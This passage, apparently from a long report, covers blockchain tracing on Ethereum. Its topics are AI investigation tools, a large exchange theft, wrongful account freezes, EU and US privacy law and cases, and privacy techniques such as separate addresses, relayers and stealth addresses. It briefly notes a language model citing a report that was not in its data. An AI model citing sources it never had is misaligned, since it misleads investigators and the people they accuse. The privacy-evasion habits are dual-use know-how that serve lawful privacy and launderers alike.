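Much less is public about how the largest firms analyse Ethereum. Their advertising of AI does not mean they use GNNs. TRM Labs, Elliptic and Crystal Intelligence all introduced AI investigators or assistants in 2026. TRM's turns written requests into investigative steps, which is a different task from classifying accounts by their position in a graph. A customer who asks why an exchange has blocked a deposit may learn only that a vendor's software rated the deposit as risky.

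### Chain, the AI workspace from Chainalysis

On November 19, 2026, Chainalysis opened a limited preview of Chain, a workspace in which AI agents search the firm's data for investigators. Most of the value was already in the firm's database, which, according to the product page, covers more than 450 billion mapped transactions, over 180,000 identified entities and more than 10 million past investigations by the firm and its customers.

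Chain mainly saves labour. The investigators who followed the Binance money could ask it, in plain English, to find where funds had come out after crossing a bridge to another blockchain. They had previously needed several tools for this. Chain also draws transaction graphs, writes reports, and saves an investigator's method for reuse on other addresses. Customers can connect it to outside AI systems, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

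An employee of the payment company MoonPay says in a testimonial that Chain cut a 45-minute investigation to five minutes. A testimonial on a sales page is weak evidence, but even a much smaller saving would make it worthwhile to examine accounts that nobody previously had time for. Small account holders have had some protection because investigations took so long, and they are losing it as investigations get faster.

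Greater speed doesn't make the underlying links more accurate. If a cluster wrongly includes a stranger's address, a report based on it will repeat the mistake. Language models can also introduce errors. UniDetect's model, for example, cited a Europol report that wasn't in the transaction data. Chain's product page gives no figure for how often the product's answers are wrong.

A database of this kind is also a target for intruders. Chainalysis (2026) disclosed on October 30 that an intruder using AI agents had entered its systems that month and obtained names, email addresses and role labels of people who use its platform. The company had found no sign that the intruder had read case files or query results. If someone did copy a firm's private labels, the owners of the labelled addresses could do little about it, because their transactions would still be public.

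### Following the Binance money

Chainalysis' *The \$6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) places the start of the theft at around 4:20 p.m. New York time on October 29. The thief used an Ethereum wallet funded through Tornado Cash. Signed authorisations then let a Binance account run the thief's code, apparently through EIP-7702's delegation feature, and the code swept out the account's assets.

Binance knew which accounts the money had left, and the ledger showed where it went, so investigators could find the first suspicious addresses without a classifier. This is much easier than searching 323 million addresses for unknown offenders, because nearly all the money moved in the first step is stolen. The risk of flagging an innocent person grows later, as the money passes through exchanges, bridges and trading programs that many people use.

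The thief rushed to get rid of stablecoins before their issuers could freeze them. About \$500 million went to a single wallet, which swapped \$325 million of it for ether worth \$285 million in nearly 20 minutes, a 12% loss, presumably because such a large and rushed trade moved the price. The remaining \$175 million went to other wallets. The first freezes had started by 5:14 p.m., 54 minutes after the theft began. The US Secret Service, however, says its investigators identified and froze stolen funds within minutes.

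According to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, stablecoin issuers and the Arbitrum Security Council, a committee with emergency powers over the Arbitrum blockchain, froze nearly \$2.7 billion. That is 42% of the \$6.36 billion TRM Labs counts as stolen. The thief still held \$2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer. The freezes required tracing, but tracing couldn't stop the ether and bitcoin from moving, though investigators could see them too.

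Frozen money has not necessarily been recovered. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than \$1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says that the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than \$2.9 billion by November 23, but doesn't give a separate figure for each. According to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), Binance has not confirmed how much it has received back. The department has asked a court to transfer ownership of \$1.1 billion of the total to the government. Thompson's *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of \$1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (2026) reports that those funds were in USDC at 36 addresses, and Circle has stressed that its freeze doesn't decide who owns them.

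For much of the remaining money, investigators have addresses but no owners' names. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen \$6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that a court in Abu Dhabi authorised Binance to pursue up to \$6.5 billion in assets, including funds in identified wallets. To notify the holders, the exchange's lawyers sent tiny payments with a link to the order to more than 23,000 bitcoin addresses, according to *Binance serves court notices to 23,000+ bitcoin addresses* (CoinLab, 2026). Each payment permanently and publicly marks the address that receives it, even if the tracing was wrong about that address.

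Chainalysis and TRM Labs named the North Korean hacking group TraderTraitor as the culprit. TRM Labs based its judgement partly on similarities with earlier thefts, including the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI had already attributed to the group, so the identification depended on work outside the ledger. Binance had not confirmed the link when the Associated Press published *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to \$6.3B hack on Binance* (2026), but the Justice Department later made the same attribution.

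### Frozen accounts

A freeze can reach the wrong people. On the day of the Binance theft, a federal judge in Colorado, in a separate case, ordered Binance and another exchange, OKX, to freeze customer accounts connected with 27,304 addresses on the Tron blockchain. The private plaintiffs in that case accuse two networks, Huione Group and Xinbi, of laundering criminal money. CoinLab's *Binance freezes accounts under US court order, innocents hit* (2026) reports that Binance acknowledged on November 23 that the order may have affected unrelated accounts.

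One user says he lost access to 332,871 yuan, or about \$47,000, although he had traded only on Binance and had broken no rules. Another reportedly can't access roughly 400,000 USDT. Both claims come from the users themselves, and CoinLab had seen no court documents about either case. Some of the money may have passed through the accused networks without the users' knowledge, in which case the tracing was correct but the users were wrongly suspected.

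The addresses came from lists in the plaintiffs' filing, and the exchanges' customer records linked them to people. CoinLab doesn't report how the plaintiffs chose the addresses. They probably traced transactions in some way, but there is no sign that they used a GNN. If only 1% of the listed addresses had no connection with the case, that would be 273 addresses.

Binance says it can't lift the freeze on its own. It gave its explanation one day before the deadline for objections, and a hearing is due on December 17, seven weeks after the original order. Affected users have to show where their money came from, probably with a lawyer's help. For a small balance, the lawyer could cost more than the account holds.

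A stablecoin issuer can freeze coins held at someone's own address, outside an exchange, without knowing who the owner is. To get the money back, the owner has to come forward and prove that the address is theirs, so even an innocent owner may have to give up their pseudonym to remove the suspicion.

### Guilt by association

Nobody can refuse an incoming payment on Ethereum. In August 2022, days after the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash, someone used it to send 0.1 ether each to the addresses of well-known people. Justin Sun, the founder of Tron, complained that the website of Aave, a lending service, had blocked his address. Aave's developers said a screening service from TRM Labs had flagged several recipients of these payments, and they fixed the problem.

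The victims' addresses were already public, so disclosure or existing labels identified them. The flag came from the simplest form of graph analysis, detecting a direct payment between two addresses.

A screening program can flag fewer innocent accounts by measuring what share of an account's money is suspicious. Suppose a fundraising account received 30 ether from 300 donors, and one of them gave 0.1 ether from a theft, or about 0.33% of the total. A rule that flags any account that received stolen money would flag this one, but a rule with a 1% threshold would not. However, thieves can stay below a threshold by splitting their payments and mixing them with legitimate money, so a more lenient rule also misses more crime.

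GNNs can wrongly flag innocent accounts that have traded with guilty ones, because message passing combines an account's features with those of its neighbours. A model can learn that a single small payment to or from a guilty account means little, but only if its training data contain innocent accounts with guilty counterparties, and few such accounts are labelled. People who trade mostly with strangers, such as small merchants and fundraisers, are therefore at greater risk of being wrongly flagged.

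### Donations, gambling and medical bills

An address's history becomes sensitive once somebody has labelled the addresses it pays. Béres and colleagues, for example, used ENS names to link some Twitter users to gambling and adult services. The users had disclosed their own names and addresses, so no leak or GNN was involved.

Donations can expose people in the same way. A donation to Ukraine that is legal where the donor lives can still be dangerous to make in public, because the Russian government can also read the ledger. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, said in 2022 that he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. His donation became known through this disclosure, not through tracing.

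There is much less public evidence about health payments, and the clinic payments in Lena Novak's file are invented. But a clinic that printed one Ethereum address on all its invoices would expose its patients' payments, just as a charity with a public donation address exposes its donors' gifts. The clinic could prevent most of this exposure by giving each patient a separate address, provided it didn't later collect all the money at one address.

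### Robbery and kidnapping

In January 2025, kidnappers in France abducted David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom in cryptocurrency. His position at the company was public knowledge, so the kidnappers could conclude without analysing the blockchain that he might own a lot of cryptocurrency or know people who did.

Leaked customer files can also endanger people who are not publicly known. Ledger's 2020 data breach exposed the names, postal addresses and phone numbers of about 272,000 customers. In 2025, the exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers to copy data on 69,461 customers, including home addresses and account balances. It is hard to establish whether a leak led to a particular robbery, but both files contained information useful to a robber, who could use it without linking any blockchain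 addresses.

Graph analysis could help criminals choose victims. A leaked shop record doesn't show whether a customer owns \$200 or \$2 million, but a public ENS name and a linking tool might. Linking an account to the wrong person is also dangerous, because a robber may not believe a victim who says the money belongs to someone else.

Tracing can also help after an attack. TRM Labs reports that Coinbase traced \$3.5 million that a violent gang had stolen from cryptocurrency holders, and that this helped convict the gang.

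### Governments and their opponents

In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers against truck convoys protesting against COVID-19 rules. Police sent exchanges a list telling them to stop handling transactions with more than 30 cryptocurrency addresses. The organisers had publicly asked for bitcoin donations, so the identification came at least partly from their own disclosure. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that the government's use of the powers had been unreasonable.

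A government with fewer legal limits could start from the published donation address of a banned opposition group, list the accounts that had paid it, and demand the donors' names from exchanges. Labels and customer records would be enough to find careless donors. Address linking could help identify those who had donated from a separate account, and police who don't have to defend their evidence in open court might act on a weak link.

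Officials are interested in combining these sources. In a November 2026 speech that Torpey quotes, Raymond Chan of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority imagined an AI agent that would combine blockchain analytics, customer information, monitoring of suspicious wallets and rapid freezing. There are good reasons to want such a system for fighting money laundering, which was Chan's subject, but its list of suspicious wallets could just as easily contain the addresses of a newspaper or a strike fund. The ICE contract raises a similar concern, although Torpey reports no evidence that the agency has used blockchain tools against political opponents.

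Torpey argues that banks now offer more privacy than public blockchains, because a bank's records stay with the bank and whoever can compel it to hand them over. That seems right for an account with a known owner. Ethereum could still be more private for an account that nobody has named or linked, but the owner can't know how long this will last.

### New models and old transactions

Improvements in tracing also apply to past transactions, so an address that passed under an old version of a screening system could fail under a new one without having made another transaction. Korolev compared the current version of the screening system with its predecessor on the same labelled Ethereum addresses. At an alert rate of 0.1%, the current version found 83% of the 22,621 known addresses, up from 76%, an increase of about 1,600 addresses. The known addresses include automated agents as well as addresses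 connected with financial crime.

Korolev's system can process its whole graph in a few hours, so a company can rescreen every address each time it changes its model. New labels can also change how past transactions are judged. When investigators identify the owner of one address, everyone who ever dealt with that address now has a known counterparty. Some of them may then appear to have paid a criminal, even if the payment was made years before anyone could have recognised the owner as one.

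A better model can also remove flags from some addresses. Korolev's alert rate fixes the number of flags, so each newly flagged address replaces another. The owners of addresses that drop off the list may benefit the next time they use an exchange, but that doesn't make up for the weeks when their money was frozen, and companies that copied the old label may still have it on file.

Some methods need data recorded at the time of the payment. For example, internet traffic can identify the sender of a 2019 payment only if someone recorded that traffic then. The payment itself stays on the blockchain, where any later model can analyse it. If Lena Novak closed her fundraising account today, a future model could still misclassify it as a phishing account, and an exchange could then freeze whichever account she was using by that time.

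## How the law treats inferred identities and privacy tools

European data protection law covers an Ethereum address if somebody could realistically connect it with a person, and it can also cover a model's guess about that person. US constitutional law gives the same information little protection. Two federal appeals courts have let investigators trace cryptocurrency payments and obtain exchange records without a search warrant. People in the United States may use mixers for lawful purposes, though a jury convicted one of Tornado Cash's developers in 2025. From July 2027, EU law will forbid exchanges from keeping anonymous customer accounts.

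### When an address is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an "identified or identifiable" human being. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this definition to blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines treat an address as personal data when it can lead to a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", which a data breach can supply. Some respondents to the public consultation wanted the guidelines to exclude addresses altogether, but the EDPB (2026) refused.

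An exchange's main address is not personal data, because it belongs to a company. The invented address 0xd2f0…77a5 is personal data, because it appears next to Lena Novak's name on her website.

An address whose owner only one company can name is harder to classify. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a similar problem in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the commenters. The *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that coded data of this kind is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". It may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB could identify the commenters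 when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

By this reasoning, an address could be personal data for an exchange that has the owner's passport on file, but not for a student who has only downloaded the ledger. The student loses most of this advantage by publishing a data set. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data that may reach someone who can identify the people in it counts as personal for the transfer itself and for the recipient, and indirectly for the sender. A public data set of labelled addresses would certainly reach tracing firms.

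The draft also interprets identification broadly. A person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others in a way that makes different treatment possible. In one example, an advertising company receives only a code derived from each visitor's device, with no name or email address, and uses it to choose advertisements. The EDPB considers those visitors identifiable. An exchange that blocks deposits from an address because of a risk score also treats the owner differently without knowing a name. If courts accept this view, nearly every address that a private person reuses will be personal data for the firms that screen it, and the Court's ruling will help those firms very little. The text is not final, and the consultation closed on October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy (2026).

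In November 2025, partly in response to *EDPS v SRB*, the European Commission proposed adding a paragraph to the GDPR to narrow its definition of personal data. Under one passage, data passed to someone who can identify the person would become personal only for that recipient, which conflicts with the EDPB's position on senders. Member states resisted, and IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association, reports that a leaked draft of February 20 had removed the new definition. In March comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Austria welcomed the removal, while Sweden still wanted a clearer definition.

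The EU member states settled their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymised data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament still has to agree, and *Ranking* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the privacy parts of the package. The existing definition applies until the two sides reach a deal.

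### When a model's guess is personal data

The draft anonymisation guidelines come closest to addressing inferences made by trained models. They count "incredibly complex analyses and inferences" among the means of identification, which surely includes those made by a GNN. They also provide a test for supposedly anonymous data, which the data fails if it allows an inference that is both "specific", meaning about one identifiable person, and "meaningful". An inference is meaningful if it can affect the person's rights or interests, depends on the data in question, and could not come from general knowledge about the population.

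One can check for this dependence by comparing the inference drawn from the full data with the one drawn from a version produced without the person's records. Suppose a linking model matches Novak's two addresses using the whole ledger. Without her transactions, it has nothing to match, so the inference depends on her data. But a classifier may also learn that accounts with hundreds of small payers are often phishing accounts, and it would learn this with or without Novak's data. The EDPB gives a similar example of a bank that uses old loans to learn which kinds of borrower default. The general pattern doesn't make the old loan data personal, but a prediction about a new applicant is personal data about that applicant. Likewise, a "phishing" label on Novak's account would be personal data about her.

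To count as identification, an inference doesn't have to be certain, but it must be accurate enough, and come with enough confidence, for someone to single out the person and treat them differently. The EDPB gives the example of a model that estimates the salaries of everyone in a large organisation but gets only one right, with no way to tell which. It doesn't count this as identification. BERT4ETH, which ranked an owner's second address first in about 20% of cases, is in a similar position if its user can't tell which answers are right. Reliable confidence scores can bring a model's output under the GDPR, because they let its user act on the strongest matches.

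Data protection law also covers wrong guesses. The EDPB's predecessor wrote in 2007 that information need not be true to be personal data, and the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. If a tracing firm holds a false "phishing" label for Novak's address, she can demand a correction, but she must first find out about the label and prove that the address is hers.

Data can also become personal over time. The draft recommends repeating the assessment periodically because identification gets easier, and it expects AI agents to make it even easier. A researcher who published a data set in 2021, when nobody could realistically identify the account holders, might have to treat it as personal data today.

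The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The same argument could apply to a tracing firm whose risk score leads an exchange to freeze an account automatically. The EDPB's blockchain guidelines discuss automated decisions only for smart contracts, and mention inference only in a list of things to describe in a risk assessment.

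### Erasure on a permanent ledger

The GDPR lets people demand the deletion of their data in many situations, but Ethereum can't delete a transaction. In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB repeats that technical impossibility cannot justify breaking the law, and adds that if nobody planned for deletion, complying "may require deleting the whole blockchain". In their response to the consultation, the academics Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that this does not reflect how blockchains work, but the sentence is still in the final version.

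The EDPB offers a substitute for deleting data from the blockchain. A company can erase the records outside the blockchain that connect a transaction with a person, so that the remaining entry can no longer be linked to anyone. It can also put only a cryptographic commitment on the blockchain from the start, which becomes useless once the company deletes the original data. A clinic could register a document this way without exposing its contents. The method doesn't hide the addresses of the payer and the payee, which an ordinary Ethereum transaction has to show.

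Suppose Novak closes her account at an exchange and asks for erasure. EU rules require the exchange to keep her identity and transaction records for at least five years after the relationship ends. After that, it can delete the file that ties her name to 0xd2f0…77a5. But her old website may survive in an archive, and a tracing firm may have its own copy of the label. She would have to find each copy and ask for its removal separately. The EDPB says that for the erasure to work, nobody should be able to link her old transactions with her future ones by realistic means. That can't be achieved if she keeps using the same address, and even if she switches to a new one, a linking model could connect it to the old one.

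There is also nobody she could send a request to about the ledger itself. Under the guidelines, the operators of a public blockchain's computers may in some cases be legally responsible for the data, and are encouraged to form a joint legal entity, which Ethereum's thousands of operators have not done.

### Tracing without a warrant

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before a search that invades a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), bank customers have no such expectation in the records their bank keeps about them, because they have given the information to a third party. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, because these reveal much of what a person does and people can avoid creating them only by giving up their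 phones.

In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), the court had to decide which precedent applied to cryptocurrency. Federal agents had used an outside analytics service to identify a cluster of bitcoin addresses that belonged to a website selling child sexual abuse material. They then sent the exchange Coinbase a grand jury subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval, for information on customers who had paid any address in the cluster. Coinbase's records identified Richard Gratkowski as one of them. The agents obtained a warrant only afterwards, to search his house.

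Gratkowski argued that both the blockchain analysis and the request to Coinbase had invaded his privacy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, disagreed. It reasoned that people know anyone can read the Bitcoin ledger, and it compared Coinbase's files to bank records. It also reasoned that a bitcoin payment requires a deliberate act, whereas a phone records its location without the owner doing anything, and that few people needed bitcoin for daily life. The court added that users who wanted more privacy could do without an exchange, though this takes more technical skill.

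The weak point in this reasoning is that the ledger showed Gratkowski's payments, but software had to infer who owned which group of addresses. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), about heat scans of a home, and again in *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that police can avoid the warrant requirement by inferring something instead of observing it. But in those cases, the government had obtained the underlying data by intrusive means. Anyone can download Ethereum's data, and police may generally draw conclusions from what is public. The Fifth Circuit did not discuss how accurate an inference must be to support a subpoena. If a linking program wrongly adds a charity's address to a criminal cluster, such a subpoena will return the names of the charity's donors.

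*Harper v. IRS* concerned a much broader request. In 2016, the US tax agency asked Coinbase for three years of records on its US customers without naming any of them. A judge approved the summons, as the law requires for this kind of request, and a year later ordered Coinbase to comply with a narrower version that covered about 14,000 accounts with large transactions. James Harper, a former customer, learned in 2019 that the agency had information about him, and sued.

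Harper argued that his records were far more useful to the government than a bank statement, because once the agency knew his addresses, it could see all his past transactions with them and follow any later ones. He also claimed a property right in the records. In September 2024, the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, ruled against him on both points. It applied the rule for bank records and held that his records belonged to Coinbase. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

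Harper's first argument seems stronger than the courts acknowledged. A bank statement covers one account for a set period, while linking an address to a name exposes the address's whole history and, with a linking model, perhaps the owner's other addresses. The best reply is that the customer chose a public ledger, but that was more convincing for bitcoin enthusiasts in 2013 than it would be for someone whose employer pays wages in a stablecoin.

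### How courts test tracing evidence

Investigators can start a case with much less certainty than they need to win it. A search warrant requires only probable cause, and in 2022 a magistrate judge in Washington accepted the output of clustering software as a basis for a warrant. At trial, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are probably reliable. Judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it.

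The court in *United States v. Sterlingov* applied this test to Chainalysis's software. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that had handled money from online drug markets. Investigators had traced the 2011 payments for its internet domain through exchange accounts, and used Chainalysis's Reactor program to group the mixer's addresses. Reactor treated addresses that funded the same transaction as having one owner, and also used behavioural rules and information from outside the ledger.

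At a 2023 hearing in the Sterlingov case, Chainalysis's head of government investigations testified that she knew of no scientific study of Reactor's accuracy and could not give an error rate. The defence called the program a black box, but Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. He gave weight to the wide acceptance of the basic clustering rule and to investigators' experience of confirming Reactor's results from other sources. The defence could still challenge the method before the jury, which convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. He was sentenced to twelve and a half years. On appeal, his lawyers again challenged the Chainalysis evidence.

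Confirmation by investigators is useful but one-sided, because police check only the leads they follow. They are more likely to learn that a cluster was right than that it missed or wrongly included someone they never investigated. Estimating an error rate would require a sample of links chosen without regard to the outcome.

The ruling also offers little guidance on Ethereum, where the rule that groups addresses that pay together doesn't work, and none on GNNs. An expert can show a jury the transaction that made a clustering rule join two addresses. But a GNN's similarity score depends on thousands of learned weights, so the case for it would rest almost entirely on test results, and many of the published tests have fewer than 200 known pairs. In August 2025, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability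 requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert. The proposal contains no special standard for the accuracy of a learned model.

### The Tornado Cash sanctions

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use the mixer, even with lawfully earned money. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than \$7 billion with it, including \$455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued with financial support from Coinbase. Some had used the mixer for privacy, and one had donated to Ukraine through it.

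The law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person or group has an interest. A district court sided with the Treasury in 2023, but the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court focused on the mixer's immutable contracts, the pool programs that nobody can change or switch off since the developers permanently gave up control in 2020. The judges reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone from using these contracts, and North Korean hackers could still withdraw money even after the sanctions.

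The Treasury had argued that the contracts were also agreements or services, which its regulations count as property. The court replied that an agreement needs two parties, and that a program nobody operates is a tool rather than a service. It acknowledged that criminal use was a problem but said that updating the 1977 law was up to Congress.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025. It wanted the court case dismissed as moot, but in April the district court ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and permanently barred their enforcement. The decision depends on the meaning of a single word in one statute. It doesn't establish a right to financial privacy, and it wouldn't protect a mixer whose operators can still change the code.

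### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors can also charge the people who build a mixer. Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, stood trial in New York in July 2025 on charges of conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The prosecution argued that Storm and his partners had run a business around the contracts, with a website and a network of relayers, and kept profiting from it after they knew that North Korean hackers were using the mixer. The defence replied that Storm never held users' money and couldn't have stopped a withdrawal.

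Before the trial, Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled that a money transmitter doesn't need to control the money it moves. That ruling is hard to reconcile with 2019 guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which said that supplying anonymising software does not make someone a money transmitter. On August 6, the jury convicted Storm of the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but failed to agree on the other two charges. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

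Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not bring new licensing charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers don't control users' assets. A later administration can withdraw this policy, and developers outside the United States can't rely on it. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, another Tornado Cash developer, to five years and four months for money laundering. It held him responsible for a tool he had helped design to work without supervision. He has appealed.

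### The EU's ban on anonymous accounts

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from July 10, 2027. Article 79 forbids banks and crypto companies from keeping anonymous customer accounts, including accounts that allow "increased obfuscation of transactions", for example through coins designed to hide the payer and the amount. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban doesn't cover suppliers of wallet software or devices who don't control the user's money. Anyone in the EU will still be able to create an Ethereum address without giving a name, and the EDPB notes that the rules do not ban obfuscation "in all cases".

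The law will put pressure on users indirectly, through exchanges, which have to know their customers and assess the risk of transfers to and from addresses that people control themselves. EU rules already require an exchange to check that an address belongs to the customer when more than €1,000 moves between that address and the customer's exchange account. Each check creates a new record that connects a name with an address. Exchanges may also reject money from a mixer, even though the law doesn't require it, because the risk isn't worth the fee they would earn.

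Article 76 of the same regulation is one of the few rules written for decisions by AI. It lets companies use automated systems, including AI, to assess customers, but a human must meaningfully review any decision to refuse or end a business relationship, or to change how closely the company checks a customer. The customer can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision. These rights don't extend to reports of suspicious activity, which companies must keep secret from the customer. The article sets no minimum accuracy, so an exchange could comply while using a model whose flags are mostly wrong, as long as an employee properly reviews each case.

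## Address hygiene and privacy protocols

Ethereum users can make it harder to link their addresses and identify who owns them by keeping the addresses separate or by using protocols that hide part of each payment. Both approaches often fail because of small mistakes. Researchers linked 26% to 66% of payments through the privacy service Umbra to their recipients, depending on the network, and matched 18% of ether withdrawals from Railgun to a deposit, all without breaking any cryptography. A user's privacy also depends on how careful other users are, because a pool can hide a person only among users whom an observer hasn't already ruled out.

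These defences do little against account-type classification, because it can work from the history of a single address. Keeping addresses separate can even make misclassification more likely, since a short-lived address used only for fundraising looks more like a phishing account than an address with years of ordinary use does.

### Habits that keep addresses apart

| Habit | Step it hinders | What stays visible | Cost |
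|---|---|---|---|
| Separate addresses for separate purposes | Linking | Each address's own history | More keys and balances to manage |
| No transfers between them | Linking | Shared habits and trading partners | Money at one address can't cover a shortage at another |
| No public name on a sensitive address | Naming | Records at exchanges, payers and access providers | Payers must copy a 42-character address |
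| Varied timing | Linking | Amounts and partners | Slower, less convenient payments |
| Default fees | Linking | Probably the owner's wallet software | Sometimes a higher fee than necessary |

If Lena Novak, the invented fundraiser, collects donations at one address and pays her clinic from another, the clinic can look up only the second address's history. A single transfer between the two would permanently link them. Anyone who has already linked two addresses therefore needs a new one for sensitive payments. Béres and colleagues advise people to keep such payments away from any address that is easy to link to their ENS name or Twitter account.

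Varying the timing of payments is hard because most people sleep and work at regular hours. Novak could use one address at lunchtime and the other in the evening, but the activity on each would still show roughly which time zone she lives in. Wallet software that held each payment for a random number of hours would hide more of this pattern, if the recipient could wait.

A fee helps an observer most when it is unusual. Kovács and Seres (2023), in *Anonymity Analysis of the Umbra Stealth Address Scheme on Ethereum*, looked for withdrawals with the same rare priority fee, the part of the fee that a user's wallet chooses. They found no matches and attribute this to the fee system that Ethereum introduced in 2021. Huseynov and colleagues cite work by Soleti and colleagues showing that fee settings can also reveal which wallet program someone uses. A person with default settings is therefore hidden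 only among that program's users, a large group but smaller than the set of all Ethereum users.

The evidence for these habits is mostly indirect. The studies count how many people a mistake exposed, but they don't measure how much privacy people gain when they stop making it.

### Paying the first fee

Suppose Novak opens a new address, 0x8f2d…61ba, for her clinic payments, and a client pays 200 USDC into it. She can't send these tokens to the clinic yet, because the network charges its fee in ether and the address has none. So she sends the new address 0.005 ether from 0xd2f0…77a5, the address on her website. Once she pays the clinic, anyone who looks up the payment can trace the ether back to the address on her website, and so to her name.

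Withdrawing the ether from an exchange would hide her name from the public, but not from the exchange. A friend could send the ether instead, but the friend would then know about the address, and the ledger would connect it to the friend.

When a user withdraws from a privacy protocol such as Tornado Cash, a relayer can pay the fee. Sponsored fees work similarly for other payments. Under the ERC-4337 standard, a user signs an instruction, a third party puts it into a transaction, and a program called a paymaster can cover the fee. An app may cover the fee for its users for free, or the paymaster may charge them in tokens.

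Both remedies remove the transfer from the old address, but the payment itself stays visible, and a relayer or sponsor may see the user's IP address. A sponsor that requires customers to log in could also learn their names.

Many people submit their own withdrawals when they could use a relayer. Huseynov and colleagues identified 6,856 such withdrawals from Railgun. In 5,175 of them, one address paid the fee and another received the money. A total of 1,825 addresses paid these fees, and more than half of them (1,049) had also made Railgun deposits, which gave observers a direct link from a deposit to a withdrawal. The team also found 124 addresses that appeared to offer relaying, so relayers weren't scarce.

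EIP-8141, a proposed change to Ethereum, could make the first transfer unnecessary by letting Novak's new address pay the fee out of its 200 USDC. Daodu (2026), in *Ethereum's EIP-8141 Would Let You Pay Gas Fees in Stablecoins*, reports that developers have scheduled the proposal for the Hegotá upgrade in 2027, although its text is still a draft.

### How a stealth address works

A stealth address is a new address that the sender creates for the recipient, who can publish a single point of contact and still receive every payment at a different address. According to *An incomplete guide to stealth addresses* (2023), Peter Todd introduced the idea for Bitcoin in 2014. *ERC-5564* standardises stealth addresses for Ethereum, and Umbra, the most popular implementation at the time of Kovács and Seres's study, works in the same way.

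All calculations start from a public point $G$ on an elliptic curve. Multiplying $G$ by a secret number is easy, but nobody can feasibly recover the number from the result.

1. The recipient picks two private keys, a spending key $s$ and a viewing key $v$, and publishes $S = sG$ and $V = vG$. Together these form a stealth meta-address. Ethereum's *ERC-6538* describes a public registry where senders can look it up.
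2. The sender picks a random number $r$ for this payment and publishes $R = rG$.
3. The sender computes $c = \mathrm{Hash}(rV)$ and pays the address that belongs to the public key $P = S + cG$.
4. The recipient computes $\mathrm{Hash}(vR)$. This is also $c$, because $rV$ and $vR$ both equal $rvG$. If $S + cG$ matches the address that received the money, the payment is theirs.
5. The private key for the new address is $s + c$, which only the recipient can compute.

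An example with ordinary numbers shows why the sender and recipient compute the same number. Let $G = 5$, $s = 7$, $v = 3$ and $r = 4$. The recipient publishes $S = 35$ and $V = 15$, and the sender publishes $R = 20$. The sender gets $4 \times 15 = 60$ and the recipient gets $3 \times 20 = 60$. If the hash of 60 is 2, the new public key is $35 + 2 \times 5 = 45$ and its private key is $7 + 2 = 9$, since $9 \times 5 = 45$. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find $s$ by dividing 35 by 5, but the elliptic curve prevents this.

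The recipient's wallet has to run the check in step 4 on everyone's stealth payments. The Ethereum Foundation's Institutional Privacy Task Force (IPTF) describes an optional "view tag", a short marker that speeds up this search. Recipients can also give their viewing key to a company that runs the search on their behalf. The company can't spend the money, but it sees every payment they receive.

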